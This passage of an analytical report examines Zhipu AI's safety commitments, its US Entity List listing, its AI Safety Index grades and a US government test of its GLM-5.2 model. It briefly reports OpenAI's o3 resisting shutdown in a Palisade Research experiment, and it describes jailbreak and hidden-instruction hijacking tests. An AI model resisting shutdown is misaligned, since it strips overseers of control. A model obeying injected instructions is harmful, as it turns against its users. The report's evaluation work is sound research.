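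- Alibaba has set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property.

These measures are sensible, and a bank choosing a supplier would want to know about them, but they do little to address severe risk. CAICT uses Alibaba's requirements as its example of how a company sets "red lines and bottom lines", which here means staying within the law and protecting users. It turns to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to illustrate how a developer should decide how much frontier risk to accept. This choice suggests that no Chinese signatory had set out comparable limits, or at least none that CAICT considered as good an illustration.

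There is no sign that anyone had checked the disclosures by January 2026. CAICT's report presents testing as a future step, which could use controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to confirm that companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. It cites a pilot in Singapore in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and the organisers published the lessons. CAICT has a large benchmark and could probably do something similar.

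Its lack of independence would be a problem, though. CAICT drafted the pledge, recruited the signatories and published their answers. It also describes the exercise as a success in a report written with acknowledged help from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile. The July disclosures therefore show that companies were willing to answer a state think tank's request, but the totals reveal little about whether their models are safe. CAICT gives no breakdown, so outsiders also cannot tell whether listed companies disclosed less than unlisted ones.

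### The revised text, and a dispute about DeepSeek

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank released a revised pledge. Members of CnAISDA launched it as the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a Chinese security news site's repost of CAICT's announcement, contains the full text in Chinese and English.

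The first five commitments are almost unchanged. In the sixth, signatories now also promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. This addition is closer to the concerns of the Seoul text, although the revised pledge does not name the fields or the situations. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including dialogue with foreign counterparts, sharing experience in assessing and preventing risks, and training to narrow the global gap in AI skills.

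The revision added a general clause on misuse, but it also removed the original sixth commitment's mentions of agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", leaving the pledge with no reference to control. CAICT remained concerned about control, however. Its January 2026 report describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests.

The English and Chinese versions seem to be written for different readers. The English version calls voluntary commitments essential for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society. The English version of the December pledge had already referred to the trust of "the global community". This suggests that impressing foreigners was one purpose of the commitments from the start, before the United States added Zhipu to the Entity List.

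Western observers soon disagreed about whether the July text was a second round of commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) described it as one in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, and wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". A reader commented on the article that this was highly misleading. The reader argued that the text was just AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that had disclosed their practices that same month.

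CAICT's announcement supports each side on one point. The July text is more than a work plan, because it sets out seven commitments in full, which signatories would adopt as their "code of conduct". Only a short passage covers future work, and in it CAICT says it will now pursue disclosure and testing with the companies that have signed. But the announcement does not list any companies as signatories of the new text. The organisations it names are think tanks, a university and a laboratory, the same kinds of organisation as CnAISDA's founding members.

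The reader is therefore right on the main point about DeepSeek. The list was not published, so DeepSeek can't be called conspicuously absent from it. Unless Elmgren and colleagues had seen a list elsewhere, the July text is no evidence that DeepSeek had lost interest in safety commitments. Only the comment supports the claim that DeepSeek disclosed its practices, since CAICT's report gives only the number of companies.

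By January 2026 the December 2024 pledge had 22 signatories, five more than at the start, although CAICT does not name the new ones in its report. CAICT still reports signatures and disclosures under that pledge, and describes the July text separately as a way of building further consensus.

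## The United States puts Zhipu on the Entity List, January 2025

Three weeks after Zhipu signed the Chinese Commitments, the United States added it to the Entity List. BIS announced the decision on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and it took effect the next day. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a commentary from just after the announcement, Zhipu was the first Chinese language-model company on the list. That is true only of companies whose main business is language models, because Huawei and SenseTime, which also build them, were already listed.

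### Ten companies and one sentence of reasons

The Federal Register rule names ten Zhipu companies: the parent, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine subsidiaries. Six have addresses in Beijing, and the others are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each subsidiary needs its own entry, so the restrictions don't cover any that Zhipu founds later until BIS adds them or the suspended 50 per cent rule returns.

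All ten entries have the same terms. Sellers need a licence for every item subject to the US export rules, including American-made printers as well as AI chips, and officials apply a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way to a port on 16 January could still go to Zhipu on the old terms if the seller exported them by 18 February.

In its one-sentence explanation, the End-User Review Committee found that the ten companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not identify a military customer, a contract, a research project or a weapon. The committee was more specific about the eleventh company in the same rule, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which it accused of co-developing lithography technology (used to print circuits onto chips) for advanced Chinese factories. An outsider can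 look for evidence of a lithography project, but the finding about Zhipu is too general to check.

The committee did not publish the facts it relied on. BIS's press release repeats the reason almost word for word, and the US government does not appear to have released any supporting evidence since. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had intelligence about a particular military programme or relied on something more general, such as Zhipu's links to the state. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) takes the second view, describing the listing as a "double-edged effect" of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government.

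Later reports sometimes overstate the accusation. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* says US officials alleged that Zhipu was working with China's military. This goes further than the rule, which accuses Zhipu of advancing military modernisation. A company could do that by publishing research that the armed forces then use, without dealing with them.

US officials have given more detail about DeepSeek than about Zhipu, though DeepSeek is not listed. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report, a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and of trying to obtain advanced US chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List that year, but the Trump administration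 held off on listing it to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. These allegations are also unproven, but they are specific enough for DeepSeek to dispute. The comparison suggests that the amount of detail the government discloses about a company is a poor guide to whether it will list it, so the government may have had more evidence against Zhipu than it made public.

### The "Footnote 4" claim and Zhipu's current status

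Geopolitechs also reported, apparently wrongly, that Zhipu had received a "Footnote 4" designation, which BIS uses to extend the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, software or components. In the rule, each Zhipu entry cites only section 744.11, the general provision for the Entity List, and has no footnote. A June 2026 copy of the entry for one subsidiary, *Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu Technology Co., Ltd*, has the same wording, so BIS had apparently not added the footnote by then.

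The mistake may have come from a second rule. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added 16 other organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore, and news reports combined the two groups. BusinessWorld, for example, counted Zhipu among 25 companies based in China and two in Singapore. The 16 included Sophgo, which had ordered a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that matched one found in a Huawei AI system. Extending the restrictions to foreign-made goods would be more obviously useful against a company that orders chips in Taiwan than against a developer of language models.

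The footnote would matter most for foreign-made equipment that US rules do not otherwise cover. It would matter less for the most advanced American AI chips because the United States had already restricted their sale to all of China, as TechCentral noted at the time.

Zhipu was still on the Entity List on 24 April 2026, when Base, a website that combines government screening lists, last confirmed the parent company's entry. Its copy of the Shanghai subsidiary's entry is more recent. There is no sign that the committee has removed Zhipu since, so the company was probably still listed in October 2026. Base shows no match for Zhipu on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes the assets of those named on it. Zhipu's absence from that list helps explain why international banks and law firms kept working with the company.

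### Zhipu's statement

Zhipu responded on 15 January, before the rule took effect, with a statement on the Chinese social network WeChat. Geopolitechs reproduced it in full in Chinese and English. The company strongly opposed the decision, which it said lacked a factual basis. Most of the statement describes its models and products. Zhipu argued that being listed would "not materially affect" its business because it had mastered the core technology at every stage of building a large model.

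Zhipu's denial was as general as the accusation. The company did not say whether it had military customers or whether the armed forces used its open-weight models, though it may not know the latter, since anyone can download them. It also did not mention the Seoul Commitments, which it could have cited as evidence of good faith.

Zhipu promised to keep taking part in the global AI arena while "adhering to the highest safety standards" and to principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. The word translated as "arena" means competition, which makes the Chinese text a little sharper than the English. The Chinese word for "safety", 安全, can also mean security, so the promise could refer to protecting customers' data as easily as to preventing a catastrophe. Zhipu named no standard or deadline. The promise shows little more than that the company still wanted an international reputation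 for safety on the day of the announcement.

### Did listing hurt the business?

The prediction about the business is easier to test. Zhipu trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, whose *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of 724 million yuan, up 132 per cent. Growth in Zhipu's first year on the Entity List was therefore between the rates of the previous two years, 117 per cent in 2023 and 151 per cent in 2024. The annual loss rose by 60 per cent to 4.7 billion yuan, but it had nearly quadrupled in 2024, before Zhipu was put on the list.

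Zhipu also kept selling to foreign customers after the listing. In the first half of 2025, customers in Malaysia and Singapore provided 11 per cent of its revenue from installing models on clients' own computers, up from none a year earlier. A very small amount came from other foreign countries, including the United States.

When Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in late 2025, it told investors that being on the Entity List had done little damage because it had not relied on any item subject to the US export rules between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025. Its directors therefore expected no material harm in the near future, assuming that Washington did not widen the restrictions, and its sanctions lawyers agreed. Zhipu discussed its Entity List status separately and left it out of the twelve major risks it summarised for investors.

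The prospectus is better evidence than the WeChat statement because its directors accepted joint and individual responsibility for its accuracy, according to saranormous, an unofficial online copy. But the period it covers ended only five and a half months after Zhipu was put on the Entity List, and its wording leaves room for indirect dependence. Zhipu gets much of its computing power from outside suppliers. If a supplier sells Zhipu time on American chips, Zhipu can depend on those chips without ever receiving one. The company warned investors that a disruption to its computing suppliers, or a change in their prices, could hurt it.

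Zhipu's capital expenditure fell by 84 per cent in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, while its spending on research and development rose by 45 per cent, according to its annual results. The fall in capital expenditure is weak evidence that Zhipu was finding hardware harder to buy, since the company may instead have preferred to rent computers or have finished a round of purchases in 2024.

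#### Chips and cloud services

By early 2026 Zhipu did not have enough computing power. It reported in its results that demand had exceeded supply since February, which it attributed to a surge in the use of AI agents. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent, and by March its API prices were 83 per cent higher than at the end of 2025. Zhipu continued to attract customers despite the increases, but with more chips it could have served more of them.

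It is hard to say how much of this shortage is due to the Entity List, because no public data separates the effect of the listing from that of wider US controls on advanced semiconductors. eWeek writes that the listing limited Zhipu's access to certain US technologies and suppliers, which follows almost automatically from the licence requirement. It also notes that the wider controls affect many Chinese AI companies. Unlisted companies faced those controls too, so the listing accounts only for whatever Zhipu lost on top of them.

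Zhipu has responded by working more closely with Chinese chipmakers. It says it designed parts of its GLM-5 software around domestic chips and that its models now run on them about as efficiently as on leading international ones. The company's efficiency claim is about running finished models, and training new ones is usually more demanding.

Foreign computing is a possible alternative. In the same results, Zhipu said it was exploring partnerships with overseas computing platforms, which would receive a share of the revenue, so it had not given up on foreign infrastructure a year after being put on the Entity List. Exploring partnerships is some way from having contracts, though, and a platform that uses American chips would have to consider whether serving a company on the list was worth the legal risk.

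#### Raising money

Zhipu still attracted investors when it went public in Hong Kong. It sold its shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion (US$6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Trading began on 8 January 2026, almost exactly a year after its addition to the Entity List. The international law firm Linklaters advised on Hong Kong and US law, and Conventus Law reports that the offering raised about HK$4.35 billion. More than HK$2.98 billion of that came from eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before the public sale.

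The prospectus copied by saranormous barred sales to US investors. The Entity List does not forbid buying a company's shares, so US securities law and separate limits on American investment in Chinese AI are likelier explanations. At least one of the cornerstone investors was ultimately controlled by Beijing's city government, and existing shareholders included three funds controlled by city or district authorities. State money may have filled a gap that foreign investors left. Stockopedia observed that tension between the United States and China had reduced venture funding for Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax and pushed both companies to go public unusually early. MiniMax is not known to be on the Entity List, so this pressure can't have come from Zhipu's placement on it alone.

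In June 2026 US restrictions helped Zhipu's shares. NDTV reported that they rose by as much as 48 per cent in a day after Washington ordered Anthropic to curtail foreign nationals' access to its latest models, and were trading at around HK$1,461 at the time of its report. Banks expected some of the global demand to move to Chinese developers. Zhipu used the occasion to announce an open-weight model with no restrictions on use, saying that advanced intelligence "should not belong to only a few". The following month it launched a further share sale of about US$4 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026), roughly seven times what it had raised in January.

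Zhipu's forecast therefore looks right about revenue and access to capital, but untested about hardware. The company might have been even richer without the listing, though it is hard to argue that the listing caused it serious commercial trouble.

### What listing might do to safety work

Zhipu can sell its models and raise billions while on the Entity List, so it has less reason to use safety work to please Washington than a company that badly needed to be removed. The small commercial effect also makes financial loss an unconvincing explanation for any decline in its safety work.

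Few people explicitly predicted at the time how the listing would affect safety. MLex came closest on 17 January, when it wrote that the listing was likely to affect business confidence and international cooperation. MLex was writing about cooperation in general, but joint safety work is an obvious example of what could be affected, given the legal risks for American partners. If the listing does discourage such work, closed workshops and joint testing should decline, while Zhipu's own publications should continue as before.

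Another argument is that Chinese companies learn from the listing that signing earns no goodwill. Zhipu signed in Seoul in May 2024 and was put on the list eight months later. Geopolitechs mentioned both facts but drew no lesson from them, and the argument doesn't seem to have had a prominent advocate. It assumes that companies sign partly to win favour in Washington, but Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul Commitments, and the text offers signatories no relief from export controls. Still, the listing could put off a Chinese executive who had never expected a reward for signing. If the argument is right, unlisted companies should also become less willing to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, the month after the listing, which counts against any strong version of the argument, although they may have decided earlier.

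Listing could also turn companies towards domestic institutions. A WeChat blogger quoted by Geopolitechs argued that every attempt to contain China forces its companies to pursue independent research, and added, "If Huawei can do it, then so can Zhipu." He was writing about technology, but the same reasoning applied to safety suggests that a listed company will put its effort into bodies such as AIIA and neglect foreign ones. Zhipu signed AIIA's pledge before it was listed, so only a later shift from foreign to domestic work would be evidence of this.

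Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, presented the listing as a consequence of supporting China's military. The US government's case does not involve safety commitments. Someone who accepts that case can reasonably say that a voluntary pledge should not protect a company with military ties. Signing is easy, and if it kept companies off the list, military suppliers with AI models would sign.

That argument is about what the United States ought to do, so even if listing turned out to have reduced safety cooperation, its supporters could consider the loss justified. In June 2026, when BIS had added no companies to the list since the previous October, former Commerce Department official Kevin Kurland complained to Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". His complaint was about trade, but someone who objects to sparing companies for the sake of trade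 talks would presumably also object to sparing them because they had signed safety pledges.

This position has two problems. The public cannot judge how serious Zhipu's military ties are, and so cannot judge what the listing achieved to offset any lost cooperation. The pause in new listings also shows that Washington weighs the Entity List against its other aims when it cares enough about them, and safety cooperation could in principle be one of those aims. The better reason for not exempting companies that sign safety commitments is that a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do.

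Finally, a company under suspicion may have more reason than others to show that it behaves well. This argument, too, lacks a prominent advocate, but Zhipu's promise to keep to the highest safety standards is consistent with it. A good safety record is not a recognised ground for removal from the list, so the promise would have to be aimed at someone other than US officials. Zhipu offers foreign countries national AI infrastructure under the label "sovereign AI", and a government considering a purchase might well want reassurance about a supplier that the US links to China's military. Investors have given the company less of an incentive. When JPMorgan raised its price target for Zhipu's shares in June 2026, the strengths NDTV reported were the visibility of its models and its pricing power.

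The arguments lead to different expectations about what companies will do:

| If this is right | Listed company's work with foreigners | Listed company's own publications and domestic work | Unlisted Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US partners become wary | Less joint testing and fewer closed meetings | Little change | Little change |
| Signing earns no goodwill | Fewer new international commitments | Less published for foreign readers | Fewer new international commitments |
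| Companies turn to domestic bodies | Less of all kinds | More domestic work | Some may follow if they fear being listed |
| Military ties and safety pledges are separate matters in practice | No change | No change | No change |
| Suspicion makes good conduct more valuable | More offers to cooperate | More published evidence of safety | More from those that fear being listed |

Several of these effects could occur together and partly cancel out. Joint work is also ambiguous evidence, because it can stop when either side loses interest. A safety framework is more informative, since Zhipu can write and publish one without an American partner or a US licence.

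## Zhipu's safety conduct since its listing

The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, less than four weeks after Zhipu's listing took effect. Zhipu missed it, as did several unlisted signatories. The listing is not a convincing excuse, because a company on track to publish would have written most of its framework before BIS acted. There is no sign that Zhipu had a nearly complete draft, though it may have abandoned one in protest.

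### The framework is still missing

Zhipu's conduct after the deadline is more informative, because it had plenty of time to catch up. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked the company about its safety framework in a survey for the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote the answer options, so "yet" can't be read as a promise from Zhipu. This is the most recent evidence on the question, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

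Zhipu may have an internal safety framework. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu to "publicize" its full safety framework, but told DeepSeek and Alibaba to "establish and publish" one. The difference suggests the institute thought Zhipu already had a document. By July 2026 it was advising all three companies alike to publish a full framework. An internal document may well guide Zhipu's staff, but it wouldn't meet the Seoul commitment.

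The December edition also suggested that Zhipu consider signing the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's legal obligations for general-purpose AI. It made the same suggestion to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, none of which was on the Entity List. Zhipu's failure to sign the code by then is therefore poor evidence that the listing had deterred it from making international commitments.

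### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has graded Zhipu three times since the listing. Its staff collect public evidence such as model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also survey each company about matters that companies rarely publish, including whistleblower protections and external testing.

The July 2026 edition sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall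 score between 0 (an F) and 4.3 (an A+).

| Edition | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.62 | 0.37 | – |
| December 2025 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

Zhipu had the highest score of the three Chinese companies each time, although its lead over Alibaba in July 2026 was only 0.01. All its scores were low. Its 0.88 in July 2026 was a D-, and the top scorer in that edition, Anthropic, received a C+ with 2.66.

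Comparing these numbers requires caution because the method changed between editions. The panel shrank from eight experts in December to seven in July, with two leaving and one joining. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much of a change comes from the company and how much from the people grading it. If four experts grade a domain and one is replaced by someone who gives a C (2.0) instead of an F, the domain score rises by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08. Three such replacements could account for a change the size of Zhipu's fall between December and July.

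Other companies' scores are some evidence that the panel had not simply become harsher. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by less than 0.1 each, and Meta's rose. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, but these can't easily explain Zhipu's fall because both belong to the domain of current harms, where Zhipu improved from a D to a C-. Its grades fell from a D+ to an F in risk assessment, from a D to an F in governance and from a C- to a D in information sharing.

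The scores don't show an obvious effect of listing. Between December and July, Zhipu lost 0.24 points, more than Alibaba (0.11) but less than DeepSeek (0.55). The American company xAI, which can't be on the Entity List, lost 0.52. In the previous interval, Zhipu and DeepSeek had both improved, by 0.50 and 0.65. However, all three editions came out at least five months after the listing, so they would not reveal an immediate drop in Zhipu's safety work. They show only that it did not keep getting worse relative to the others.

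The index also reflects a point of view, since several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The French company Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the method penalises open-source developers, whose customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add whatever safeguards they need. Zhipu could make the same complaint, since it also releases open-weight models. The objection has some merit where reviewers look for controls that only a company running its own service can apply. But it doesn't excuse the lack of a safety framework, because an open-weight developer can also test a model before releasing it and write down what result would stop the release.

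### Who answered the survey

Zhipu answered the institute's survey for both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the Entity List, answered neither. This is probably the best evidence that Zhipu remained willing to deal with foreign safety organisations after its listing.

Answering the institute's questions is riskier for a company than making a general statement about responsibility. The institute told companies in advance that it planned to publish their responses in full, and the questions are specific enough to produce embarrassing answers. Several of Zhipu's answers were embarrassing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that participation by more than half the companies "shows that they care". That is a generous reading, since a company might also answer to get a better grade or because it is about to sell shares to the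 public. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer, though they could have sought the same benefits.

The survey is weaker evidence about closer cooperation, such as joint testing or closed workshops, because a company can answer it without receiving anything that US export rules control.

### What Zhipu says about its own safety work

The July 2026 edition reproduces Zhipu's answers, but the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies claim.

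| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety staff | A "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
| Outside testing before release | None commissioned from independent organisations |
| Model version | The company released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations |
| Dangerous fine-tuning | Tested only for deceptive alignment or autonomy |
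| Notifying authorities | A written policy requires prompt disclosure to a regulator if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk |
| Emergency response | All five measures on the institute's list |
| Plan for controlling advanced AI | An internal plan exists, but the company has not published it |

Zhipu's safety team works on blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), on software that detects harmful requests, and on controls for its online service. The institute had asked companies to distinguish this product safety work from longer-term research, such as studying how a model might come to deceive its developers. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research, though it could still have researchers who do it part-time. Reviewers credited the company with some proactive safety research built into its products.

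#### Emergency plans and open weights

Zhipu's most impressive answers concern emergencies. It said it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also said it could quickly restrict what a model does and had held a live emergency drill. It reported having a named incident commander, staff on call around the clock, and 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk. The reviewers credited Zhipu with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure.

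These measures matter mostly for models that Zhipu runs itself, since they cannot affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model. An emergency plan for an open-weight model would need to focus mostly on the period before release, when the company can still decide not to publish the weights.

Zhipu's answer on fine-tuning is therefore more worrying. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and a malicious user could do this to make an open-weight model better at a dangerous task. The survey asked whether companies had tried this themselves before release, to see how dangerous their models could become. Zhipu reported doing so only for deceptive alignment (when a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others) or autonomy, and not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

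OpenAI told the institute that it had run no such tests on GPT-5.5 either, because it does not release that model's weights. It had fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for biological and cyber capabilities and published the results. Zhipu had a stronger reason to run these tests than OpenAI had for GPT-5.5, because Zhipu regularly releases its models' weights.

#### Testing by outsiders

In the survey, Zhipu said it had not commissioned independent organisations (those with no financial or governance ties to it) to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they had. It's not certain which model Zhipu meant. The survey form still named GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's leading model, but several other companies answered about models newer than those on the form.

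Zhipu's answer looks like a step backwards, because in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had praised the company for letting third-party evaluators publish safety results without censorship. There are two innocent explanations. Evaluators can test a model after its release, so both statements could be true. The institute also refined its questions about outside evaluators for the July edition, asking companies to clarify any ties, and Zhipu may have decided that its earlier evaluators no longer qualified.

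A less innocent explanation is that Zhipu stopped commissioning such tests, either because it lost interest or because testers grew wary of a listed company. But the evaluators Zhipu used in 2025 worked with it after the listing, so the listing did not make outside evaluation impossible. Nothing in the published answers indicates that an evaluator turned the company down.

#### Promises that depend on an unpublished limit

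Zhipu reported that it must tell a regulator if its tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI reported having no written policy on notifying regulators. Zhipu's rule resembles part of the Seoul commitments, which lets companies share sensitive information with their home governments.

The policy would be more reassuring if Zhipu had published the limit. Without a framework, outsiders don't know what result would require the company to notify anyone. A company with a very high limit could follow such a policy for years without having to report a model.

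Zhipu has also not published its plan for controlling highly advanced AI. In December the institute reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. By the following spring Zhipu said that it had a plan, but that the field was changing quickly and too many uncertainties remained to publish it. Uncertainty is a reasonable argument against a rigid plan but a weak one against publishing any plan, since the Seoul Commitments let companies revise their approach as the science develops. Anthropic also described its plan as internal, but it gave the institute a link to a related document and has published a framework.

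### "Complete passivity"

In July 2026, the reviewers mainly criticized Zhipu for relying too much on the Chinese state. They wrote that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They argued that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

Half a year earlier, in December, the institute had welcomed Zhipu's willingness to defer to external authorities in an emergency as a step towards outside oversight. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can sensibly hand decisions to the government in a crisis and still need its own plan for preventing one. But a company reading both editions could reasonably wonder how much deference the reviewers wanted.

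The criticism is strongest on risks that Chinese regulation barely covers. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding Chinese national rule or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or sets out how to assess them. Officials have signalled that they intend to develop such standards, but until they do, a company that waits for instructions will have few about biological weapons or loss of human control. Zhipu also promised in Seoul to go further by setting its own thresholds.

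In Zhipu's defence, following the state's lead is normal for a Chinese company and may restrain it more than a voluntary pledge would. According to the institute's own background notes, Chinese companies often adapt to draft rules before they take effect. Regulators can fine companies that break binding rules up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and can suspend a service. The institute adds that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. Reviewers from countries where companies write their own frameworks could undervalue this, although the institute included the notes to reduce that bias.

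The institute printed the same criticism, word for word, in its recommendations to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes it hard to attribute Zhipu's passivity to its listing. If the listing had pushed Zhipu towards the state, Zhipu would probably defer more than its unlisted competitors. The reviewers did not say that it did, and they called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers.

Zhipu could also improve its governance without foreign help. In both editions, the reviewers urged it to adopt and publish a whistleblower policy. Zhipu skipped these questions in the spring 2026 survey by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others credited the company with having no reports of retaliation against employees. This is only mildly reassuring when employees have no public channel for raising concerns.

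### The US government tests GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, completed a safety and capability test of the model. BIS also belongs to the Commerce Department, so the same department restricts exports to Zhipu and tested its latest model. CAISI published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

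CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes no participation by Zhipu. The testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's online service. They followed Zhipu's published settings and reproduced some of its reported results to check that they had set up the model correctly.

The assessment is no evidence that Zhipu is willing to admit outside testers, since the company didn't have to agree to it. It shows that publishing weights exposes a company to scrutiny it can't control. The lack of contact also doesn't prove that the listing had kept CAISI and Zhipu apart, because CAISI tested DeepSeek's model in the same way and DeepSeek is not listed. For its capability tests of leading American models, by contrast, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary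 customers can't get.

#### What CAISI found

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A model this capable poses real risks, although stronger closed models were available.

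One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the available goals, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The model's safeguards gave mixed results. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber tasks that CAISI asked it to help with. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks without an overtly malicious purpose, it never refused. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request. Refusing all such work would also hinder security researchers, who build attacks to find out how serious a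 flaw is.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result does not show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen.

GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tried to hijack it. In these tests, the model works as an agent with access to emails, calendars and documents in which the tester has hidden malicious instructions. None of the 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand them for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed models. Zhipu had evidently worked on the model's security, even if it published little about it.

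The comparison with American models is limited because CAISI tested those models with the extra filters that their developers apply to the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. Zhipu's own online service may therefore be safer than the results suggest. However, the results probably overstate the model's safety when people run it themselves. They can modify the weights to remove its tendency to refuse, which CAISI did not attempt, and then they do not need a clever prompt.

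#### What Zhipu did not report

CAISI also compared its findings with Zhipu's claims. Zhipu's published coding results placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that the model can't have seen during training. Zhipu had reported no results for cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

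Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Researchers at Graphistry also suggested that Zhipu might have made the model through "illegal distillation", meaning that it had trained the model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. The allegation is unproven. Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment, but companies ignore journalists for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

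Zhipu has published no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company finds it acceptable for a model to achieve 21 per cent of the ExploitBench goals.

### What Zhipu's leaders say

Zhipu's leaders have continued to talk about severe risks since the listing. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that leaders at Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spoken more explicitly about existential risk, but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans or credible internal controls at any of the four companies.

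A statement published in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The institute tracks endorsements in its index. It is not confirmed that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement, so it can't count as evidence of the company's position. A confirmed signature would be significant because Zhang would be supporting a halt to the industry's most ambitious work, including Zhipu's. But it would be a personal endorsement and wouldn't commit the company to a threshold for its own models.

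#### Tang Jie's case for open release

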